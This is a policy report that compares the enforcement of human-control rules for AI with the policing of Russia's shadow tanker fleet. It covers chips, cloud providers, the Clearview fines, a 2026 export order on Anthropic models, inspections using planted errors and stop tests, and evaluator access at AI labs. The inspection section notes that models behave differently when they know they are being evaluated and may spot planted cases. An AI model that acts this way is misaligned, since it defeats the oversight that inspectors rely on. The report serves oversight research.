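| Malta | 1 | 50 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
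| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Gabon | 31 | 25 |
| Comoros | 26 | 19 |
| Gambia | 12 | 12 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Russia | 80 | 4 |

Ships left the large established registers, passed through those of Gabon, the Comoros and Gambia, and ended up on those of Cameroon, Sierra Leone and Russia. The database doesn't date the flags, so the order for each ship is unconfirmed, and some of the departures were probably ordinary sales before the sanctions. Panama received more ships than any other flag (157) despite its purges, perhaps partly because, as Lloyd's List found, some expelled ships kept claiming its flag. Cameroon has since begun its own purge, so it may not remain an end point for long.

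### What the remedies of 2025 and 2026 achieved

**Removal from registers** does more to protect a register's reputation than to stop a tanker, because an expelled ship can often get a new flag within days. Barbados and Palau removed all their sanctioned shadow ships, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds from May 2025.

Sanctions on individual ships have had a similar effect. They make a ship more expensive to run and give registers a reason to expel it. But sanctioned tankers still carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude in September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026). The sanctions on Intershipping seem to have achieved more with one decision because so many ships depended on it. A regulator dealing with many small operators should look for a service they all need.

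Boarding had the clearest effect on false flags. A ship flying one is legally stateless, and Article 110 of the law of the sea convention lets a warship board a ship on the high seas on reasonable suspicion that it has no nationality. On 1 December 2026, an EU naval force used this power in the Arabian Sea to board the tanker *Soufia 1*, which turned out to be stateless. By then, European countries had seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers that year, according to MarineLink's *Western Allies Consider More Ship Boardings to Disrupt Russian Shadow Fleet* (2026).

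A dozen seizures is a lot compared with the 101 falsely flagged ships in Russia's trade at the peak, though few for a fleet of about 1,000 tankers. British forces seized the *Smyrtos* in the Channel in June 2026. Windward then saw no falsely flagged tanker load Russian oil for two months, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Evolves Amid Sanctions* (2026).

Many of these ships stayed in the trade. CREA counted 107 ships that joined Russia's register between January 2025 and June 2026. About 60 of them (56%) had flown a false flag after being sanctioned. These could account for the entire drop of 56 in falsely flagged ships, although some joined Russia's register before the October peak. By September 2026, Russian-flagged ships carried 36% of the oil the shadow fleet delivered.

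The Russian flag makes boarding much harder. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), by the Estonian security think tank ICDS, points out that statelessness or a false flag had triggered every successful boarding up to July. Russian warships have also begun to escort tankers. ICDS sees an advantage in ships moving to the Russian flag, since Russia becomes legally responsible for ships that it used to disown. In practice that may not help much. After an explosion in March 2026, the Russian gas carrier *Arctic Metagaz* drifted in the Mediterranean for over a month. Russia sent no salvage operation and left the crisis to Libya, Malta and Italy.

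At the December meeting in Paris, 17 states, Ukraine and the EU signed a statement promising more boardings. The extra boardings will require more ships and crews than European navies can easily spare. They also risk a confrontation with Russia, which sent a fighter jet in May 2025 when Estonia's navy tried to divert a tanker.

In April 2026, the IMO's Legal Committee approved the ship registration guidelines mentioned earlier. Under the guidelines, registers should verify documents, keep accurate ownership records and improve oversight, according to Infomarine's *IMO approves new guidelines on ship registration* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, so registers that profit from bad ships can ignore them. They will mostly help registers that want to keep such ships out but lack the means.

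### RUSI's proposals for the registers

RUSI wants to pressure ship registries through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The FATF and its regional partner bodies evaluate more than 200 jurisdictions, and a state that does badly may end up on a "grey list" that makes banks wary of it. FATF standards already require states to freeze the assets of people and companies under UN proliferation sanctions. RUSI argues that a ship is such an asset, so evaluators should also check whether a state's register screens for sanctioned ships.

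Registries would have to identify the real owner, check sanctions lists and verify insurance before granting a flag. States would also have to test whether private registry operators are fit, and the state where an operator is based would share responsibility for that operator. This last proposal is useful because companies like Intershipping often work far from the state whose flag they sell.

There is some precedent for international reviews of registers. In 2024 the FATF's Asia-Pacific partner examined those of the Marshall Islands and Nauru. It found that the Marshall Islands register was well regulated but that Nauru's had too little oversight.

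The biggest obstacle is that the FATF's standards cover only UN sanctions, such as those on North Korea, but the sanctions on Russia's shadow fleet come from the EU, the UK and the United States. RUSI expects better checks to catch Russia's ships as well. Checks on ownership and insurance plausibly would, but a register could screen every ship against the UN list and still accept a tanker that only the EU has sanctioned.

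Reform through the FATF would also be slow, so RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* (2026) proposes that the EU and the UK publish their own list of high-risk registries. The list would be based on inspection results, failed insurance checks, fleet age, ratified conventions and the number of sanctioned ships. Most banks don't use the port-inspection rankings to screen customers, but they would probably pay attention to a government list. If they refused business with ships under a listed flag, the flag would lose much of its value.

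Governments have hesitated to list states for fear of offending them. RUSI would also like American support, but the United States has issued waivers that eased access to Russian oil already loaded on tankers. A list would also do little about ships that have stopped using Western banks and insurers. It is most likely to influence a register that has other customers to lose, or a state like Cameroon, which wants to get off the FATF's grey list.

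### Owners who don't need the port

Port inspections give shipowners a reason to follow the rules if they need the port. They also push some of the others into a separate trade, which lasts as long as someone will buy the cargo. A European port's threat to ban a tanker means little to an owner who sells Russian crude to India and never planned to use that port. A strict state would have the same problem with AI systems that don't need access to its market.

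Pushing ships out still has some value because it makes evasion more expensive. Russia reportedly spent $14 billion building the shadow fleet, which it would not have needed if the ordinary fleet had carried its oil. But coastal states also bear a risk, because old tankers with doubtful insurance still pass their shores. Before tightening a rule, a drafter should therefore ask where the excluded operators will go, who will buy from them, and whether the people the rule protects will still be exposed to those operators.

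## Where an AI rule could be enforced against foreign systems

Inspectors can detain a ship because it has to dock somewhere. Most AI systems can serve a user from almost any country, so a state that wants to apply a human-control rule to a foreign system needs some other place or service that the system must pass through and where the state can check it. There are several candidates, and each works for some kinds of system and hardly at all for others.

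### Four tests of a point of entry

A good point of entry meets four conditions:

1. The system can't reach the people whom the rule protects without passing through it.
2. Someone there can check the facts that matter to the rule, such as whether a person can stop the system.
3. A state that is willing to enforce the rule controls it.
4. Refusal costs the operator more than compliance would.

Ports meet all four tests for most safety defects on a container ship that trades with Europe. They fail the first test for a tanker that only sails past, and they are weak on the second for watchkeeping. A point of entry can therefore be useful even if it falls short on one test.

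| Point of entry | Must the system pass through it? | Can anyone check human control there? | Who controls it? | Does refusal hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads and airspace | Yes, for cars and aircraft | On the vehicle, yes; in a remote control room, only with access | The state where the vehicle operates | Yes, the service there ends |
| Consumer and business markets | Yes, for firms that sell openly | Business buyers can demand proof; consumers see little | The state where the customers are | Yes, if the market is large |
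| Cloud and data centres | Yes, for large models; small ones run on ordinary computers | Hardly; the provider sees the customer and the amount of computing | The states where the provider and its buildings are | Yes, unless another provider takes the customer |
| Advanced chips | Yes, for training and running large models | No | The United States and a few allies | Yes, but slowly, since delivered chips keep working |
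| App stores and payments | Only for phone apps and paid services | No, but they can ask for a certificate | The states where the stores, banks and card companies operate | Yes, for consumer businesses |
| Insurance | Only where a law or a customer demands cover | Yes, if the insurer asks for records | The state that makes cover compulsory | Yes, where operating uninsured is illegal |

A state can enforce an AI rule against foreign systems most easily on its roads and in its airspace, because a vehicle has to be physically present to do its job. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, allows pilotless aircraft to fly over a member state only with that state's special authorisation. A coastal state has no such general veto over a crewless ship passing through its waters.

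Enforcement through markets works nearly as well when the buyer is a business. A French regulator may struggle to fine a hiring-software firm on another continent, but it can fine the French employer that uses the software. That employer then has a reason to ask its supplier for proof that a person can oversee the product, which people who use a free chatbot don't ask for.

Governments have restricted payments to offshore services before. In 2006 the US Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which requires banks and card companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites. PartyGaming, a company listed in London, stopped taking American players within weeks. PokerStars, which was privately owned, kept taking them until prosecutors seized its web address in 2011. Payment controls on AI services would probably also drive out the most respectable operators first.

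Enforcing a rule through insurance depends on a law that makes insurance compulsory, as motor insurance is across Europe. The insurer of a driverless fleet could ask for records of human interventions before setting a price, and it would lose its own money if it misjudged them. If the law doesn't require insurance for an AI agent, its operator can go without. A state would also have to approve the insurers, to keep out sham insurers like those in the tanker trade.

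### Certifying states instead of firms

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to use markets and chips together. A group of states would found an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would develop minimum standards with national regulators. The IAIO would then certify states rather than firms or AI projects. The proposal is modeled on the international bodies for aviation and shipping, and on the FATF, the anti-money-laundering body.

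To earn a certificate, a state would have to put the standards into its law and show that it could reliably enforce them. The second condition would exclude the AI equivalent of a flag state with good laws and no inspectors. The FATF similarly scores countries on 11 outcomes as well as on their legislation.

The standards could require three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for each model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations and another for the firm itself. Operators of data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips would need the third, and would have to turn away unlicensed customers. The suggested standards do not include human control, but members could add it, for example by requiring each national regulator to test whether operators can halt their systems.

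Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse imports of "goods whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified states and could stop selling those states chips and other AI inputs. Trade sanctions usually suffer from free riding, because each country would rather keep buying and leave enforcement to others. To counter this, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Suppose states A and B are certified and C is not. If B keeps buying from C, B loses its own certificate and A has to restrict trade with B too, so B enforces the rule to protect its own exports.

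They concede that this stronger version would take more political will to start. If one of a few key markets left, others might follow until the agreement fell back to its weaker form or collapsed.

In the *Saiga* case, Guinea's main obstacle was that it could complain about a flag state but not disregard its flag. Certification would remove that obstacle. Aviation offers a precedent. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Mexico's rating because the country's aviation authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could not add new flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. Although the FAA was judging the authority and not the airlines, the downgrade gave the airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator.

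AI used in a supply chain, though, is harder to recognise at a border than an airliner. A customs officer looking at a container of chairs can't tell whether an uncertified model planned the factory's shifts. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products and say that export-control systems would have to develop further. A ban on AI services sold to identifiable businesses looks enforceable, but a ban on everything made using those services probably isn't.

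The politics are also harder than in aviation or nuclear power, where the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had broadly similar interests. The proposal therefore leaves open whether the IAIO would be a UN body, an independent non-profit or a partnership with companies, and it allows a small group of states to start without the rest. National regulators would inspect firms, so that rival governments couldn't use inspections to learn trade secrets. States without enough staff to do this could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them. This would suit a small country that hosts a large data centre.

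### What cloud providers can see

Developers of the largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips, and many rent them from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these companies could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI firms, much as banks do in the fight against money laundering. Trager co-authored this paper too, and the two schemes are complementary.

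Cloud providers would protect models from theft, record who uses how much computing power, verify who their customers are and broadly what they are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules.

Much of the information already exists. Billing records identify whoever pays. Counters on the chips, network traffic and electricity use show roughly how much computing a job takes, and can help a provider distinguish training a model from running one. But the provider can't tell which data a customer used, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without inspecting the customer's code and data. Confidential computing, which uses a sealed part of a chip, might let a customer prove one such fact without revealing the rest, but as of 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

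None of these measurements would show whether a person was in control. A hiring system that a recruiter checks carefully uses about as much computing as one that nobody checks. A system that needs a person's approval might pause while it waits, but a program that approves everything after a short delay would produce the same pauses.

A cloud provider is better at checking documents and shutting off service than at inspecting how humans supervise an AI system. It could refuse to run an AI agent whose operator had no valid licence, but another authority would need to test the human control that the licence certifies. Heim and colleagues suggest that a system's ability to act "with limited direct supervision" could help decide which deployed models face stricter rules.

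Their scheme also covers only the most powerful systems, which use enough computing power to stand out to a cloud provider. A tool that ranks job applicants uses far less, so the provider would have little reason to notice it. For most products covered by Article 14 of the AI Act, enforcement would work better through the customer than through the cloud provider.

A developer might try to stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues think a well-placed threshold would make this hard. If the threshold is 10²⁶ calculations and the next generation of models needs ten times as much, a developer would have to use more than ten providers, each with enough chips, without any of them noticing. This protection weakens as better methods let developers build capable models with less computing.

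Some providers also develop AI themselves or have invested in their largest customers. They would be reporting on their own business, which is a sharper conflict of interest than that of surveyors whom shipowners pay. The paper suggests remedies including spot checks, whistleblower protection and licences for providers.

The greatest weakness of enforcing a rule through data centres is that customers can use ones in other countries, as Chinese firms did when they rented chips in Southeast Asia. A state with strict rules keeps some power over its own providers' foreign data centres. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, US authorities can demand data that an American provider stores abroad. They have no comparable power over a locally owned competitor nearby, and using such powers causes friction with allies. The EU's top court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans'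 personal data to the United States.

Heim and colleagues therefore consider supplying advanced chips only to countries that supervise their cloud providers. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners stay ahead in making chips. Nussbaum also expects governments to enlist technology companies as enforcers, as they enlisted banks against money laundering, but notes that the campaign against money laundering has not been very successful.

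### What the United States has adopted

American policy has since moved towards controlling chips, mainly to keep computing power from China. The cloud proposal built on an October 2023 executive order in which President Biden told officials to make providers report foreigners who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In its last days, the Biden administration also extended export controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration chose not to enforce that rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

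Export controls still left a gap for rented computing power, because at the start of 2026 the Commerce Department did not regard cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369–22 in January to let the department regulate remote access. IAPS supported the idea in its policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* but argued that the Senate's version defined cloud services too narrowly.

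By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills, none of them yet law, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three bills. One would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and also deals with remote use of chips in overseas data centres. Another would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad. The third concerns chipmaking machines.

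The tracking bill comes closest to port inspection. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several security methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that data centre operators who know when auditors are coming can move smuggled chips before they arrive. The objection is fair, but random visits would address it.

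Tracking chips seems practical. Nvidia privately told a congressman that the bill's requirements were technically feasible, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. At the end of November, the company said it would require specialised AI cloud firms outside the United States to install software that can track its chips for government audits. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

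These measures make it easier to know where chips are, but not who supervises the systems running on them. A state that wanted to use chips to enforce human control would also need the agreement of the United States, which has so far used its position for strategic rivalry. Unless that changes, chips fail the third test for most of the world's regulators.

### Clearview AI and the limits of a fine

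Clearview AI, an American company, is an example of how much a regulator can do when a foreign firm doesn't need its market. Clearview collects photographs of faces from the open web and sells police forces and security agencies searches of its database of tens of billions of images. In May 2022, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

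The first court to hear Clearview's appeal accepted in 2023 that the company's service could affect British residents "even though it is not used by UK customers", according to 5 Essex Chambers' *A clearer view of material scope?* (2025). But the court ruled that data protection law did not apply, because Clearview's clients were all foreign law-enforcement and security bodies.

In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. According to its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the judges held that monitoring can bring a foreign firm under the GDPR even if no human does the watching. Automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use can be enough. The law also covers a firm whose data processing is related to monitoring by someone else, so Clearview could not escape it by arguing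 that only its clients monitored people. A human-control rule needs similar wording to prevent the supplier of an unsupervised system from blaming its customer, and the customer from blaming the system.

The judges sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether Clearview has to pay, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) notes. In December 2025, Clearview won permission to go to the Court of Appeal. By then, the dispute over whether the regulator had any power over the company had lasted three and a half years.

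Even a final victory might bring the regulator no money, because American courts generally don't enforce other countries' fines. A regulator therefore needs assets or business in its own jurisdiction that it can act against. Clearview has no British sales to lose, so the risk of being caught barely affects its decisions.

Regulators can also consider acting against a foreign company's directors. When the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, it said it would examine whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. Directors travel and own property, so regulators can reach them more easily than a database. That is another reason for a human-control rule to put the duty on a named person.

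### The export-control order of June 2026

The United States stopped two of the world's most advanced AI models within a day by acting on the company that ran them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, by letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

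Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

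On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls a few days later, after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks, DW reported. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The order's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. Congress was still debating whether to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government had not published the letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it. A senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed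 the letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

The case is good evidence that a government can quickly halt a hosted model. Every user reached Mythos and Fable through services that Anthropic could turn off, and the company's offices and managers were within reach of the US government. But the case gives little reason to think other governments could do the same, because the United States acted as the developer's home state, a position closer to that of a flag state than a port state. France could have ordered Anthropic to stop serving France, but would have had much more trouble stopping service everywhere else. If a developer moved to a lenient country, the government with the most power over it would also be the least inclined to use that power.

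The order also affected far more users than necessary, because Anthropic had no ready way to separate them. A rule-maker can avoid this by requiring providers to be able to suspend a system for a single country, customer or type of use. Regulators will be more willing to order a suspension if it doesn't cut off everyone.

### Where the comparison with ships breaks down

Unlike the owner of a detained ship, a company whose AI agent a regulator has blocked could offer the same agent through a new subsidiary the next day, because copying software costs almost nothing. This problem affects any system whose operator can easily create companies or accounts. It matters less for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, since the developer can withdraw every copy at once. A ban should therefore name the model and the people behind it as well as the company.

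Models with downloadable weights cause a more lasting problem because they never have to pass through a point where a state can enforce its rules. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 before the June order, people who had downloaded them could have kept using the model, and recalling it would have meant finding every copy. But many users of such models are still easy to reach. A German bank that runs a downloaded model to assess borrowers has an address and a regulator, and the AI Act's duties on deployers will apply to it. Anyone who runs a very large model for many users also needs a data centre. The main gap in enforcement is individuals and small groups who run smaller models privately.

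A foreign service on the open web, such as a chatbot or an agent that books travel and moves money, can serve people in a country whose government has banned it. The state can order internet providers to block the site, but users can disguise their location. Payment controls help if the service charges a fee. Most people won't go to much trouble to reach a banned service when a lawful one works as well, so an imperfect block may still protect the majority. It does little to protect people who seek out a system because nobody supervises it.

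The hardest cases are systems that harm people without seeking them as customers, such as Clearview and automated fraud, hacking and election propaganda run from abroad. Since there is no sale to forbid or local user to fine, the state can ask the cloud company that hosts the system to shut it down, or prosecute the people responsible if they ever come within its reach. A human-control rule adds little against deliberate criminals, who already ignore the law. It could do more about firms like Clearview, which operate openly, hire lawyers and contest their fines in court.

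## How to check that human control is real

An inspector checking human control has to find out whether the supervisor would notice the system going wrong, and whether they could and would then act. The inspector can't learn this from computing records, so has to examine the supervisor's work directly.

### What the law requires of the supervisor

A supervisor must understand the system, have the authority to overrule it, have time to consider each case and be able to stop it. Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act address understanding, authority and the ability to stop the system, but neither sets a minimum time per decision.

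Under data protection guidance, the person's part in a decision must also be "meaningful". *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals, and finds that the word has little legal meaning. Green quotes the EU's data protection authorities, who wrote in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and Britain's regulator, which warned in 2020 that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

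Seven of the 41 documents call for meaningful involvement. Together, they suggest that reviewers must understand how the system works, have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice. None provides a standard for deciding whether a particular arrangement qualifies.

The SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, mentioned earlier, offers a more practical test: whether the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan, although a bank employee could in principle have decided otherwise.

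An inspector can apply the same idea by checking how often the final decision follows the machine's output. But the EU judges set no threshold for "strongly", and frequent agreement doesn't prove that human control is missing, because a careful reviewer will also agree with a good system nearly every time.

### Why a person may add little protection

Green argues that most people can't do what oversight rules expect of them. He cites a long line of research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong.

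People who overrule a system often make matters worse. American judges frequently rejected an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, which pushed up detention rates. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. An inspector who looked only at how often judges overrode the software might have concluded that human control was working well.

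In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, however, child welfare staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores families for risk. People can therefore catch a machine's mistakes in some workplaces, and an inspector has to establish whether they can in the one being inspected.

Most of this research covers risk scores, face matching and older forms of automation, and all of it predates 2022. Newer systems make fewer mistakes on many tasks. That is good for the people affected but probably makes supervision harder, because someone who has just approved 500 correct answers has little reason to read the next one closely. Newer systems can also write convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

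Green's critique is about people who judge individual decisions as the system makes them, so it applies most directly to a human in the loop. People on the loop have similar trouble paying attention. The safety driver in Tempe had a working brake pedal and full authority to use it, but she wasn't paying attention.

Green would require government agencies to publish evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He worries that a weak oversight rule is worse than no rule, because it makes a faulty system look safe and lets its owners blame a junior employee. His proposal would prevent some bad arrangements, but a firm could still double a supervisor's workload a year later, so regulators would need to repeat the tests.

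### An inspection from start to finish

To find the supervisor, the inspector picks a few past hours at random and asks who was on duty. The firm should be able to give names, which the inspector compares with payroll and login records. If one person's account was active for 20 hours in a day, several people were sharing it or a program was using it. The inspector also counts how many systems each person was watching.

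Training and authority are the next things to check, and the best way is to interview supervisors without their managers. Interviewers can ask what the system tends to get wrong, when the supervisor last overruled it, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor who can't name a single weakness of the system has probably not had useful training. Working conditions matter as much as formal powers. Supervisors have an incentive to agree with the system if they must write a paragraph to reject an output but only click once to approve it, or if they earn a bonus for speed.

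The inspector, rather than the firm, should then draw a random sample of cases from the logs. For each case, the log should show what the system recommended, when the case appeared on screen, which documents the supervisor opened, what they decided and when. Independent reviewers then decide the same cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the supervisor's decision. This is the most expensive step, but it lets the inspector estimate how many errors the supervisor missed.

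The inspector can use the full logs to measure how often supervisors override the system and how long they take. Averages are not enough to show whether anyone is reading the cases, but separate figures for each person, for easy and hard cases, and for the start and end of a shift can help.

**Planted cases** give the most direct evidence. The inspector slips cases with known errors into the normal workflow and counts how many the supervisor catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures. The cases should vary in difficulty, and the firm has to block any real consequences, for example by using fictional applicants. Some planted cases should contain no errors, to expose a supervisor who rejects anything unusual.

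Testing a supervisor with a few planted errors proves little. A supervisor who catches 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of such errors in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching 60 out of 60 would lower that limit to 5%.

The test should cover the whole product as the supervisor uses it, including the screen and any software built around the model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that an evaluator of AI agents who tests only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. A capable system might also detect a planted case. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to the group's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Inspectors should therefore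 also use real errors that were discovered later.

Finally, the inspector chooses a moment when a halt is safe and, without warning the shift beforehand, has the supervisor stop the system while the inspector times it. The inspector then checks what stopped, because an AI agent may have queued payments or passed tasks to other programs, and these could continue after the main screen goes dark. The test is worth repeating with the network disconnected, since a stop button that needs the network won't work when the network fails.

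When a human is on the loop, there may be few approvals to count, so the inspector can instead stage an alarm and measure how long the supervisor takes to notice, understand and respond to it.

### One supervisor and 600 decisions an hour

Suppose a lender's AI system decides 600 loan applications an hour, and a single supervisor has to approve every decision. The supervisor has six seconds for each. If reading an application properly takes 90 seconds, one person can read 40 an hour, and the lender would need 15 supervisors to read them all.

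Suppose the system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, or 12 an hour. The supervisor overrides three decisions an hour, which corrects two errors and introduces one. The lender therefore makes 11 wrong decisions an hour instead of 12.

A human supervisor formally approves every loan decision but removes only one error in twelve, and under the SCHUFA approach a court would probably treat these decisions as automated. If an inspector had independent reviewers re-examine 300 approvals, the inspector would expect to find about five mistakes. If the inspector planted 60 errors that were as hard to spot as the real ones, the supervisor would catch about ten. Spread over ten seven-hour shifts, they would make up only one case in 700, so the supervisor would be unlikely to notice the test.

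The six-second average isn't enough to tell whether the control is real. The supervisor might spend two seconds on each of 570 routine cases and 82 seconds on each of 30 that the system has flagged as doubtful, which also adds up to an hour. If nine of the 12 errors are among those 30, this is a sensible use of one person's time. If most of the errors are in cases the system didn't flag, the supervisor spends most of the hour on the wrong files. The inspector should therefore plant some errors among the unflagged cases.

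### What a nominal supervisor looks like in the data

A low override rate can mean that the system works well, that the supervisor is not paying attention, or both. The table gives invented figures for three supervisors who each override five decisions in 1,000.

| | Errors by the system | Errors the supervisor corrects | Correct decisions the supervisor spoils | Wrong decisions at the end | Share of planted errors caught |
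|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good system | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Nearly all |
| Hurried, with a poor system | 50 | 5 | 0 | 45 | About 10% |
| Rejects at random, with a good system | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | About 0.5% |

A regulator who looked only at the override rate could not tell these supervisors apart. Requiring a minimum override rate would be even worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to reject a few decisions at random.

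Other patterns are stronger signs that supervision is only nominal. The supervisor may take about as long over a complicated case as over a simple one, approve files without opening them, clear them in batches just before a shift ends, or approve them at suspiciously regular intervals. Any one of these can have an innocent explanation, since an experienced reviewer can deal with a simple case in seconds.

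The best natural test of human control comes when the system gets worse. Suppose a faulty update triples the error rate for two weeks before the developer finds the problem. Supervisors who were reading the cases should have overridden more decisions during those weeks. If their override rate stayed flat, they were probably not catching many errors before the update either.

Firms will adapt to whatever the inspector measures. A firm that expects a check on decision times can disable the "approve" button for 30 seconds while the supervisor looks at something else. Planted errors are harder to game, provided the firm doesn't know which cases contain them.

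### How far outsiders can see inside AI companies

These checks require access to staff, logs and live systems. Evaluators have recently gained some of that access at two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. They assess models and safety practices rather than enforce a human-control rule, but the terms of their access show how much companies will currently allow without a law requiring it.

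Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to EconoTimes, the six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories.

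OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to that. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication.

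| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
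| Further limits on publication | None stated | Nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions or a refusal to confirm affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

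METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the missing material, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused in a letter of 4 December. White cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping other developers go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

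The dispute at OpenAI is about how much access outside assessors get. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessor groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

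By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assignment to "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

These terms would severely weaken an inspection of human control. Suppose a supervisor tells the inspector that nobody on the night shift reads the files. Under Apollo's terms, the inspector could not report that statement unless the company confirmed it or the inspector proved it another way, such as with planted cases. Staff messages would show whether managers had told supervisors to hurry. A ban on publishing results about internal models would hide how well people control the systems a company uses for its own work.

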